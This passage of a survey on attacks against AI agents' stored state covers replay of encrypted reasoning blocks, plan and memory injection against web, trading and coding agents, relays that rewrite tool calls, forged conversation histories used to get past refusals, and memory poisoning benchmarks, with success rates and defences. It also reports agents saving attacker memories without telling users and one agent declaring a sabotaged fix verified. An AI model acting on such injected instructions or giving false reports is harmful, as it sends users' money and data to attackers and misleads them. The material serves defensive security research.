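**Guessing.** A server that numbers its baskets in order makes them as easy to guess as FatBrain's session numbers. SEP-2567 advises servers without a login system to generate handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would then need, on average, about 5 × 10²¹ years to find a particular basket. (The proposal suggests version 4 UUIDs, a common type of random identifier, which have only 122 random bits. The difference has no practical importance.)

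Making a handle random doesn't protect it once somebody has seen it, and handles will turn up in chat logs, in prompts for other agents and in text that users paste elsewhere. For servers with a login system, Alexander recommends checking the handle together with the user's identity on every call. He compares a handle to the ID of a Google document, which appears in the web address but doesn't give everyone who sees it access. A server without a login system has nothing else to check, so anyone with the handle can use it until it expires.

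Alexander argues that handles make an old problem easier to see. The Python kit's session manager had looked up sessions by ID without checking that the request came from the user who started the session. Someone with a valid login could therefore take over another user's session by learning its ID.

The advice in SEP-2567 isn't binding, because the protocol doesn't recognise handles as a separate kind of data. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is firmer, saying that servers "MUST NOT treat possession of a state handle as authentication". It suggests storing each item under both the handle and the user's ID, and taking that ID from the verified login, not from anything the client sends, so that Ben's request for Ana's basket finds nothing.

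This arrangement is safe but makes sharing harder. Alexander claims that one benefit of handles is that a user can pass a basket to a colleague. A server that allows this must keep a list of who may use each basket, much as Google Docs does for documents.

**Swapping.** An attacker might also get the model to use the wrong handle. *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) describes a malicious tool response that supplies an identifier the attacker controls, which the model then uses in later calls. This is an induced write, and it resembles session fixation on the web. The article gives no figures for how often models use a substituted handle. Pik's employer sells software that monitors agents on users' computers.

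Checking the user's identity stops the simplest version of the attack. If the agent presents the attacker's handle with Ana's login, the server rejects it because the basket isn't hers. The check doesn't help when both handles belong to Ana, for example when she has one connection to a test database and another to the live one. If a web page leads the agent to use the live connection when she meant the test one, the handle still matches the user, and the server carries out the command. To prevent this, the server could require separate confirmation for changes to the live database, or the developer could withhold that connection from agents that read web pages.

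### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Model vendors also give clients protected state. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and vendors usually hide this reasoning, though they may show a summary. When the client keeps the conversation, the vendor may have no copy of the reasoning for the next call. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore send the reasoning to the client in an encrypted block, which the client returns with the rest of the history.

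Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes how the cryptographer Matthew Green tested these blocks in May 2026, after noticing an error message about a "signature" while setting up OpenClaw with Claude. The blocks appeared to use authenticated encryption. They grew longer when the model reasoned for longer, and changing any of the protected data caused an error.

Green then returned genuine blocks in places where they didn't belong:

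| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered block | Rejected | Rejected |
| Older block in the same session | Accepted | Accepted |
| Block from another session | Accepted | Accepted |
| Block from another account | Accepted | Accepted |
| Block from another model | Accepted | Mostly refused |

He inferred that each vendor probably used a single key for all its customers. The encryption showed that the vendor had produced the block, but not that the reasoning belonged to the current conversation.

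Acceptance alone doesn't show that a block affects the model. In most of Green's trials, the model gave no sign of having read the transplanted reasoning. But in one trial, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in the first session, and when Green placed that reasoning block in a new session on a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it. A replayed block can therefore influence an answer, but Green doesn't report how often this happens. He also tried to make models reveal information they had been told to keep out of their answers, and they mostly refused even after a replay.

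The risk depends on who can add blocks to a request. A developer who calls the API directly can already write most of the conversation. But if a public chatbot's server accepts structured messages from visitors, a visitor could obtain a block through their own account and insert it into the chatbot's history, where the model would treat it as its own earlier reasoning. Green advises developers to filter what they accept from users.

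Green reported the results to both companies. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green found that decision reasonable but still thought vendors should stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that replay could expose hidden reasoning and proposed binding each block to its user, session and position in the conversation. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the researchers as saying that the vendors acknowledged their report and that the same attacks then stopped working. The results therefore describe the services as they were earlier in 2026. The statement doesn't show what each vendor changed or whether every kind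 of replay now fails. Anthropic binds reasoning to the earlier messages on several recent models.

### The text around the protected block

In Green's tests, a reasoning block from one conversation worked in another with entirely different messages, so the block did not protect the messages around it. Someone could have changed the travel agent's plan from "wait for a yes" to "reserve it with the saved card" and left the reasoning block intact, and the vendor would have found nothing wrong with the block.

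Anthropic's newer check would catch that change if the model had produced reasoning after writing the plan. It wouldn't cover a tool result that arrived after the latest reasoning block. Suppose a relay changes the fare in a new search result from €210 to €120. The model reads the false fare, reasons about it and returns a block tied to the altered history. If the developer later corrects the fare, the corrected history fails the check.

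The vendor can't fix this alone because it never received the original search result. The airline's server could sign the result, but MCP's integrity rule applies to `requestState`, not to ordinary tool results, the user's messages or the agent's plan. A developer can protect the whole history with a chain of hashes, but this won't detect a fare that was changed before the history was recorded.

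## Experiments in which the attacker edits the state directly

Signatures and encryption can expose an edit to an agent's state, but many agents don't use them. Researchers test such agents by inserting a false plan or memory themselves and counting how often the agent then acts as an attacker would want. These experiments assume that the attacker already has write access, so a 50% success rate means that half of the edits worked. It doesn't measure how often attackers get that access.

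### An attack as a change to one part of the context

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write an agent's context at step *t* as a tuple:

`c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)`

As before, *p* is the user's prompt, *d* external data, *k* fixed knowledge and *h* the history. The agent takes the sequence of actions *a* that the model rates as most probable:

`a_t = argmax P(a | c_t)`

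An attacker adds content δ to one part of the context, producing a new context c* = c ⊕ δ. The attack works if the new context makes the agent highly likely to take an action that the attacker chose and that would not have been legitimate before. The definition also limits the size of the change, ‖δ‖ ≤ β, but the experiments don't give β a numerical value. In most of them, the attacker adds a single entry.

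A later study by Patlan and colleagues adds the plan *P*, so the attacker has four places to put δ:

| Attack | Changed context | Example with the travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h) | The request itself contains a malicious instruction |
| Indirect prompt injection | (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h) | A hotel's web page contains one |
| Memory injection | (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ) | The history contains an approval the user never gave |
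| Plan injection | (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ) | The plan tells the agent to pay without asking |

Suppose the model gives "show the user Flight B" a probability of 0.7 and "pay" a probability of 0.2. If the agent always takes the most likely action, it shows the flight. To make the agent pay instead, an edit only has to make paying more likely than any other action. Real agents usually add some randomness to the choice, which is one reason researchers run each test several times.

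### Plan injection in web agents

The June 2025 study tested two open-source agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Browser-use chooses one step at a time, based on the user's goal and a record of its earlier steps. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into subtasks and a separate component that carries them out. After each step, the planner checks progress against the plan and revises the plan if needed. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the decisions in both agents, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini operated the browser.

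The attacker could add text to the stored context but couldn't change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. Patlan and colleagues compared three kinds of edit. A non-contextual edit, such as a step in a recipe search that sends the user's address to a website, is unrelated to the task. A task-aligned edit, such as a recommendation for a particular grocery app, is on the same subject as the task. A context-chained edit adds intermediate steps that make the attacker's goal look like a natural continuation of the task.

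The researchers used two benchmarks. The one for plan injection covered only Agent-E and had four categories of 15 tasks each. They ran every task five times.

| Category | What the attacker wanted | Non-contextual | Task-aligned | Context-chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | A chosen opinion in the answer | 70.7% | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Advertising | Promotion of a product | Lower than task-aligned | 78.7% | Not tested |
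| Privacy | Personal data sent to an outside site | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Fact | A false answer | 0% | 18.7% | Not tested |

The agent was much better at resisting false facts than false opinions, probably because it could check a fact against what the model knew or what it found on the web. Nothing on the web contradicts a plan to name a particular product the most influential of all time. By the same reasoning, a false record of a user's approval should be harder to resist than a false fact, since no web page shows whether the user said yes.

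According to the abstract, context-chained edits raised success on the privacy tasks by 17.7%. The rate actually rose by 17.7 percentage points, from 35.6% to 53.3%, which is a relative increase of about half. A rate of 35.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 75 runs, so the researchers may have run the privacy tasks a different number of times.

The other benchmark used both agents and 45 tasks from WebVoyager, which tests agents on real websites. The attacker always tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. A language model wrote each injection to fit what the agent was doing at the time, which made the attack stronger than a fixed text. Without defences, prompt injection and edits to the stored context each succeeded more than 80% of the time.

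The researchers then either added a warning about tool misuse to the system prompt or put markers around web content and told the agent to treat it as data. On Agent-E, these defences greatly reduced the success of prompt injection, even when the attacker inserted text into every page the agent retrieved. A single context-chained edit to the plan still succeeded in 46% of cases. Browser-use has no separate plan, so the researchers edited its memory instead, and up to 63% of those attacks succeeded. Task-aligned edits succeeded in 20.6% of cases on Agent-E and 31% on Browser-use. Agent-E's planner therefore gave some protection, but much less against an edit that fitted the task well.

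The paper uses "up to 3x" for two different comparisons. In the abstract, it compares plan injection with similar prompt-based attacks. In the introduction, it compares context-chained edits with non-contextual ones, which matches the Browser-use results of 63% and 19% respectively.

The markers surrounded the web content but not the plan, which helps explain the contrast with prompt injection. Developers could put markers around the plan too, but a plan is of little use to an agent that treats it as mere data.

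### A cryptocurrency agent with a shared history

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. According to Patlan and colleagues, bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps wallet keys away from the language model. The model outputs a transfer request, and a plugin that holds the key carries it out. This stops the model from leaking the key but doesn't stop it from sending money to the wrong person.

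The researchers demonstrated a direct write by placing an instruction in the agent's database that changed the recipient of future transfers. A user then requested a transfer on a test network, with nothing injected into the request, and the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address. This single demonstration doesn't provide a success rate. The Financial Cryptography 2026 version of *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, leaves direct database writes out of its experiments because such writes require a more powerful attacker.

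Both versions show the risk of letting users share a conversation history. ElizaOS stored conversations from every user and platform in one database and gave the model parts of this history with later requests. The researchers inserted a false exchange into the database by sending a message on the chat service Discord. When someone later asked the agent on the social network X to transfer money, it sent the money to the attacker's address, whether or not that person had seen the Discord message.

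That false exchange was an induced write, but someone who edited the database directly could have reached the same people. A separate history for each user would have confined the Discord message to the attacker's own conversations, but it would also have removed a feature that customers wanted. Online investment groups use these agents to recall past debates and decisions, so the agent has to remember what all the members said.

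### How models respond to false memories

The same researchers built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure the effect across many tasks. It has 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attack cases, in which the attacker tries, for example, to change the token in a trade or reverse a vote. For these tests, the researchers put the false entry into the model's context as if the agent had just retrieved it from memory, rather than editing a real database.

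The main comparison used 135 multi-step tasks, 564 attack cases and four models. The researchers delivered the same core text either as a memory or inside a tool result. The tool-result version had a persuasive introduction that named the user and the model, while the memory version had only a neutral one. Every system prompt included an instruction to treat marked content as data, and this time the markers covered memories too. One prompt added a security warning, and another required the user's confirmation before any transaction.

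The table gives the results for trading tasks, with prompt injection before the slash and false memories after it.

| Model | Basic prompt | Security warning | Confirmation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% / 95% | 55% / 94% | 11% / 54% |
| GPT-4o | 75% / 96% | 22% / 74% | 4% / 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% / 79% | 12% / 64% | 11% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Under 1% / 74% | Under 1% / 57% | Under 1% / 36% |

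False memories succeeded more often than prompt injection in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, task group and system prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the most resistant of the four models, but its resistance to malicious tool results didn't extend to false memories, and it followed 55.1% of them overall.

Attacks succeeded less often under the confirmation prompt partly because the agent did very little. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 68 of the 78 trading tasks under the basic prompt but only 11 when it had to ask for confirmation, probably because the benchmark had no user to answer. Attacks under the confirmation prompt still succeeded 44% of the time, which is more often than GPT-4o completed ordinary tasks. Some of the false memories stated that the user had already approved the action.

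The comparison also changes the message role along with the storage location. A sample transcript shows the false memory arriving in a user message and the prompt injection arriving in a tool result. Vendors train models to give user messages more weight than tool results, so some of the gap may come from the role rather than from any special trust in memories. Real products do sometimes deliver stored text in user messages, as Claude Code does with `CLAUDE.md`.

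Prompt injection detectors helped little. In tests with GPT-4o, the best of three missed about half of the false memories, and another raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. Patlan and colleagues suspect that detectors look for commands, while a false memory looks like a record of something the agent has already accepted.

Extra training worked far better. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 examples with false memories and 3,000 ordinary ones. In a test of 121 attacks on simpler, one-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or two attacks. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, so an attacker who knew about the training might do better by writing a different kind of memory.

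### Forged records of completed checks

A false memory doesn't have to contain an instruction. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave agents forged records of their own past work. One agent had to validate patient data before importing it into a medical database. The forged records claimed that another part of the system had already validated data of this kind. Other forged records cited these as precedent.

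The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent behaved safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged one. By this measure, the attack on the medical agent worked in all 50 trials on each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, it worked in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Those two agents could also see search results or product listings when they made their decisions, whereas the medical agent had only the forged records. A travel agent might likewise have only its history to show whether a user approved a fare.

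The attacker also labelled the records as verified and named the agent as their source. Provenance labels don't protect against direct writes if the attacker can write the labels too. A defence that compared each record with the majority also failed, because the attacker had added enough records to form the majority.

The researchers' own filter looked for features typical of forged records. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 genuine records. In a preliminary test, however, it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew which patterns it looked for and reworded the forged records.

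The published figures can't show whether this filter is better than the extra training in CrAIBench. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) points out that no shared test applies the same attacks to different defences under identical conditions.

### Histories supplied by website visitors

Some services let any user write to the agent's state. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported in March 2025 that users could get past the refusals of many AI systems that trusted the conversation history sent by the client, while services that stored the history themselves weren't vulnerable to this.

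This kind of access exists outside the laboratory. Kaya and colleagues report that seven of the eight website plugins that accept history from a visitor's browser let the visitor forge both the assistant's messages and system messages. Forged histories made prompt injection three to eight times as successful. None of the eight plugins showed any sign of such attempts in the site owner's control panel, so an owner could easily miss them.

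These visitors were manipulating a chatbot in their own conversation, which limited the harm they could do to others. The risk would be greater if the chatbot could issue refunds or look up other customers' orders.

### Relays that change the model's answer

A relay can attack an agent without persuading the model of anything. It can wait for a good answer and replace the tool call in it, and the agent then carries out a call that the model never made.

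*Rewriting the Response Path* (May 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers ran their own copy of new-api, a popular open-source relay, and used it to weaken the security of code the models had written. The tasks were real bugs from Django, a framework for building websites, and programming problems from the APPS collection. Each task had public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security check.

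| Result | Unaltered answers | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Django: code passed the public tests | 58.1% | 51.7% |
| Django: code failed the security check | 10.5% | 69.0% |
| APPS: code passed the public tests | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| APPS: passing code had the weakness | 0% | 99.7% |

The pass rates barely changed, so a developer who relied on the public tests would probably not have noticed the attack. In one case, which used the production version of Claude Code, the relay changed one line of a correct bug fix and reopened a known security hole. All the tests passed with each of the five models, and the agent reported that the fix was verified.

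The Django percentages cover only 12 of the 18 bugs the researchers selected, because they could not reliably insert a weakness in the other six. The paper's introduction also says that the public tests still passed in the 69.0% of cases that failed the security check, which can't be right if only 51.7% of the altered code passed the tests.

The attack also worked on other kinds of agent. On the Agent Security Bench, which covers ten types of agent, altered answers redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because prompt injection has to get past the model's training and a relay doesn't. For the same reason, better-trained models would not solve the problem.

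The number of people exposed is harder to estimate. The researchers looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Of the 25 that were interactive agents or chat programs, 23 let users supply their own credentials or choose another server. Relays are therefore easy to use with such programs, but these figures don't measure how many users choose a dishonest one.

**The signing defence.** The researchers propose that the model vendor sign the parts of each answer that determine what the agent does. These are the tool calls, with their names and arguments, and the field that shows why the model stopped. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. The signature covers this value:

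`b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩`

Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the answer that the agent will carry out. The function *H* computes a hash. The function κ puts the data into a standard form, because honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would break a signature on the exact text. Including the session, turn and request ties the answer to its place in the conversation, so a relay can't reuse a genuine payment call from an earlier turn.

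A dishonest relay might remove the signature, so the program on the user's machine has to know in advance which vendors sign their answers and reject any unsigned answer from them. It also needs to get each vendor's key from somewhere the relay doesn't control.

In the tests, this defence rejected every altered answer and none of 694 ordinary ones. It typically added about 3 milliseconds to a request that took nearly 18 seconds. The tests of ordinary traffic covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, not answers that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts between vendors' formats. The researchers ran the signing software themselves on the relay, but in real use a vendor would have to adopt it.

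The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose. If the travel agent's model writes its plan as plain text, a relay could change "wait for a yes" without invalidating the signature. Codex updates its plan through a tool call, so the signature would protect that plan. The design also has an optional layer of authenticated encryption for the whole message, which should reveal changes to prose.

### Tests on newer models

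Apart from the relay study, these experiments mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models. It planted malicious rules in the files of Claude Code and Codex, then gave the agent an ordinary task, and ran each test ten times.

| Model | Expose a private login key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
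|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looked like a normal requirement for the project. This fits the plan-injection results, where an edit worked best when it suited the task. GPT-5.2's score of 0% for the package is misleading because the model accepted the rule but didn't run the installation. In one example, it copied the rule into `AGENTS.md`, a more trusted file, and told the user to install the package.

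Ten trials can't rule out a moderate risk. An attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of experiments. Results also varied between repeated tests, with Haiku 4.5 exposing the key in eight of ten runs in one experiment and six of ten in another with the same first task. Each rule was in a different file, so the results don't show how much of the difference between columns came from the goal and how much from the location.

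These tests show that newer models still follow some false state, but they can't show how far the success rates of plan injection and the CrAIBench attacks have fallen, because they don't repeat those experiments. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested whether agents could recognise and resist poisoned memories, and also found large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.9 overall, GPT-5.4 scored 63.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored 45.1. These scores combine several measures and aren't attack success rates.

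Gadgil and colleagues also looked at later sessions. In the experiment where Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in six of ten first sessions, it did so in all ten later ones. The researchers think this was because the first session had left the malicious code in a project file, where it looked like an established pattern. Deleting the planted rule would not have removed that code.

Models that noticed an attack didn't always remove it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the rule about the login key and wrote a safety rule in its place. Opus 4.7 refused to follow the login key rule but left it in the file every time. When it found the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and asked whether to delete the rule. That caution is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes instructions could remove genuine ones. But if the user ignores the warning and later switches to a cheaper model, the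 rule will still be in the file and the new model may follow it.

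## Experiments in which the agent writes the attacker's text

Other experiments test induced writes, in which an agent saves an attacker's text during an ordinary task. Researchers call this memory poisoning, a term they also use for direct edits.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an example in which a user gives an agent a document and asks a question about it. The document also contains a rule unrelated to the question, which the agent saves. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account to the guest list, which reveals the event to the attacker.

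*MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that most research on agent memory has measured how well agents retain and use information, rather than whether they should have kept it.

### The steps of an induced write

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe saving and retrieving with two equations. A session *t* begins with the user's request *x*. The request, the agent's actions, their results and the final answer together form the session's record, τ. When the session ends, the memory system uses this record to update the memory *M*:

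`M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)`

Before each session, the memory system searches the existing memory for anything relevant to the new request:

`c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)`

Here *U* is everything the system does when it saves, which may include extracting facts or merging notes, and ρ is its search method. The software gives the model the retrieved text *c* along with the request.

Suppose the travel agent starts with an empty memory, M₀:

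1. In session 1, the user asks for a comparison of hotels in Oslo. One hotel's page claims that this user always prefers to stay there. The page is a tool result, so the claim becomes part of τ₁.
2. The session ends, and the system computes M₁ = U(M₀, τ₁). It saves two notes: the user is visiting Oslo, and the user prefers that hotel.
3. In session 2, the user asks for a room in Oslo. The search c₂ = ρ(M₁, x₂) returns both notes.
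4. The model reads the notes and the request but not the hotel's page. Nothing in the second note shows where it came from, so the agent books the hotel.

The attack fails if *U* discards the claim, if ρ doesn't return it, or if the model ignores it.

### Four write channels

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a June 2026 study, identifies four ways for outside text to enter an agent's long-term memory:

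| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the saved text | Example with the travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction | A hotel page tells the agent to save a preference |
| System-prompt rule | Information that seems to fit a standing rule, such as "save anything useful" | The model's judgement | A page presents a false booking policy as fact |
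| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model that writes the summary | A page repeats its claim so that the summary includes it |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A completed task that the agent may need to repeat | The agent's judgement | The agent saves its booking steps, including one that came from a page |

The researchers also built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks of six kinds. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, with both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, they checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the instruction affected the result.

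In the table, "saved" is the share of attacks that got into memory, and "used" is the share of those that later affected the agent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attacks that succeeded at both steps.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Used | Both | Hermes: saved | Used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
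| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Extra step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

On average across the attacks, about 5% of attempts worked from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. Hermes has a much broader rule about what to save, which helps explain why it saved 65% of the plausible false facts and OpenClaw saved 8%. Hermes also compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that a long web page can easily reach.

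The researchers attribute the difference in later use to how each agent loads its memory. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for its own. This explanation fits OpenClaw's older daily notes better than its main memory file, which, according to OpenClaw's documentation, loads automatically.

The most successful way to write to OpenClaw's memory was an instruction to save something once the user gives a common answer such as "yes", which makes it look as if the user approved the write. Requiring the agent to ask before it saves might not prevent this, because the user could be answering a different question.

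Saved procedures pose a further risk because Hermes revises them as it uses them. If a procedure contains an attacker's step and runs without errors, the agent treats that step as proven and may build other steps on it.

In the tests involving email, Slack and web pages, the researchers put the attacker's text in a block labelled untrusted and told the agent to treat it that way. An agent that fetched the same text with its own tools might not get that warning, so these tests could understate the risk.

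### What the memory system keeps

MemoryDojo compares five memory systems. In its main test, the attacker's text appeared once, at the end of a tool result in the first session. The agent then carried out between 2 and 34 more tasks in the same domain, such as banking or travel. The researchers first used a language model to refine the attacker's text for each memory system. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

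| System | What it keeps | Text saved | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, with a core that is always in context | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
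| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |

The "Saved" column includes reworded and partial copies, which is one reason its figures are so high. The systems differ much more in what they retrieve than in what they save. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned short facts about relations that didn't include it. Memora can return the original episode along with a fact, so it returned the text in nearly every later session.

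The refined text had the largest effect on Letta, where the share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46%. In a separate test with longer series of tasks from several domains, the attack's effect faded on the other four systems. On Letta it stayed at around 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. This is consistent with Letta's design, in which the model reads a core memory every time.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases with three types of memory. They too found that a store of intact passages was more vulnerable than one of extracted facts. A store of summarised notes fell between the two, somewhat less vulnerable than the intact passages. Averaged over the models, the false memory changed the answer as the attacker intended in 62.6% of cases.

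Summarising isn't a reliable defence. A summary may drop a claim that appears once, but repeating the claim can make it look important, and on Hermes that attack got into memory 85% of the time. Summaries can also leave out the source, so a hotel's claim reads like the user's own preference.

Saved text can also spread. For example, an agent might follow a false instruction in its memory to copy every invoice to an outside address. If the memory system saves a record of this, the memory then contains both the false instruction and what looks like an example of normal practice. Yang and colleagues found this kind of spread in all five systems, more often with the refined attacks. A user who deletes only the original note may therefore leave newer copies behind.

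### Genuine memories and shared stores

Researchers disagree about whether the early attacks on agent memory would work outside a laboratory. Much of the debate concerns MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Its attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions.

An agent answers questions about medical records and saves its past answers as examples. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a passage of reasoning that leads to a different patient's ID. The agent repeats the reasoning in its answer and saves the answer. The attacker then repeats the question several times, shortening the passage each time, until the question looks normal but the agent still links the first patient to the other patient's ID. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve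 one of these examples and return the wrong person's records.

MINJA was highly successful under ideal conditions. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions are unusual, because a hospital's agent would have collected many genuine questions before the attack and the number of memories it retrieves would vary. When they tested the attack on agents that already had genuine memories, it was much less effective.

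This result makes sense because a search usually returns only a few records. The agent will probably see three false examples if the memory contains nothing else, but if it also contains hundreds of genuine questions about the same patient, the search may return those instead.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with a different attack. They loaded each memory system with about 50 genuine conversations before the agent began a series of tasks from several domains. This reduced the share of later sessions in which the system retrieved the attacker's text by over 30 percentage points for both A-MEM and Memora. On Letta, the share fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never changed what the agent did.

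The genuine conversations didn't completely protect the other systems. On Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45% of runs. A low rate per task can still be serious for an agent that someone uses every day, especially if a single bad action sends money or private data to an attacker.

**Shared memory.** MINJA also requires the attacker and the victim to share a memory. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, consider this unrealistic because users normally have separate memories. However, Patlan and colleagues attacked the trading agent ElizaOS through a history that all its users shared, and a hospital might also have good reasons to let its staff share a memory. Even separate memories wouldn't keep out text from a web page that the victim's own agent reads.

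**Repeated writes.** *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticises an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would defeat the attack.

### Attacks on one user's memory

Zou and colleagues designed eTAMP, an attack on browser agents that save a complete record of each task, including the text of every page. The attack needs neither shared memory nor access to the agent's memory store. A seller hides an instruction in a product page, which the agent reads while shopping. Days later, the user asks the same agent to research games on Reddit. The software retrieves the shopping record because the subjects are related, and the agent posts a favourable review of the seller's product.

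Restricting the agent to one website at a time might not prevent this. During the first task, the agent only reads the shop's page, which it has permission to do. The agent takes the harmful action during the second task, when it has permission to use Reddit.

The researchers tested about 280 pairs of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and classified-advertising sites. They put the poisoned record into the agent's context themselves and paired tasks on related subjects. The results therefore show how often the agent acted on a record already in its context, not how often the whole attack would work.

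The attack succeeded most often when the researchers made the browser unreliable by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing the scroll direction and scrambling typed text. Under these conditions, it succeeded 32.5% of the time against GPT-5-mini and 23.4% against GPT-5.2, compared with 3.6% and 6.4% with a working browser. The researchers conclude that "frustrated" agents are far more likely to follow a malicious instruction.

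The experiment doesn't establish this, because the hidden instruction told the agent to act only if it was having trouble with the website. That condition would rarely apply in a working browser. The researchers also raised the limit on steps from 15 to 37 for the unreliable browser. GPT-5-mini then took an average of 17.7 steps instead of 7.7, which gave it more opportunities to follow the instruction. A fairer test would use an unconditional instruction and the same number of steps in both browsers.

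Even with a working browser, GPT-5.2 followed the hidden text in 22.3% of tests when the text was disguised as an urgent system message, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 was better at the ordinary tasks, so greater ability didn't make it safer here.

#### One email

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested more of the process, from the attacker's message to the agent's later behavior. Their attacker is a stranger who can send the victim only one email and never sees the agent's response. The attack, called MemGhost, succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, doesn't tell the user, and later behaves differently because of it.

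The researchers trained a small language model to write the emails, rewarding the model when a simulated agent saved the memory without mentioning it. They then tested the emails on real agent software with a working mail server, using 56 inboxes that also contained harmless messages. The agent checked the inbox on a schedule in the background tests and at the user's request in the foreground tests.

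| Model | Background: saved | Background: full success | Foreground: saved | Foreground: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

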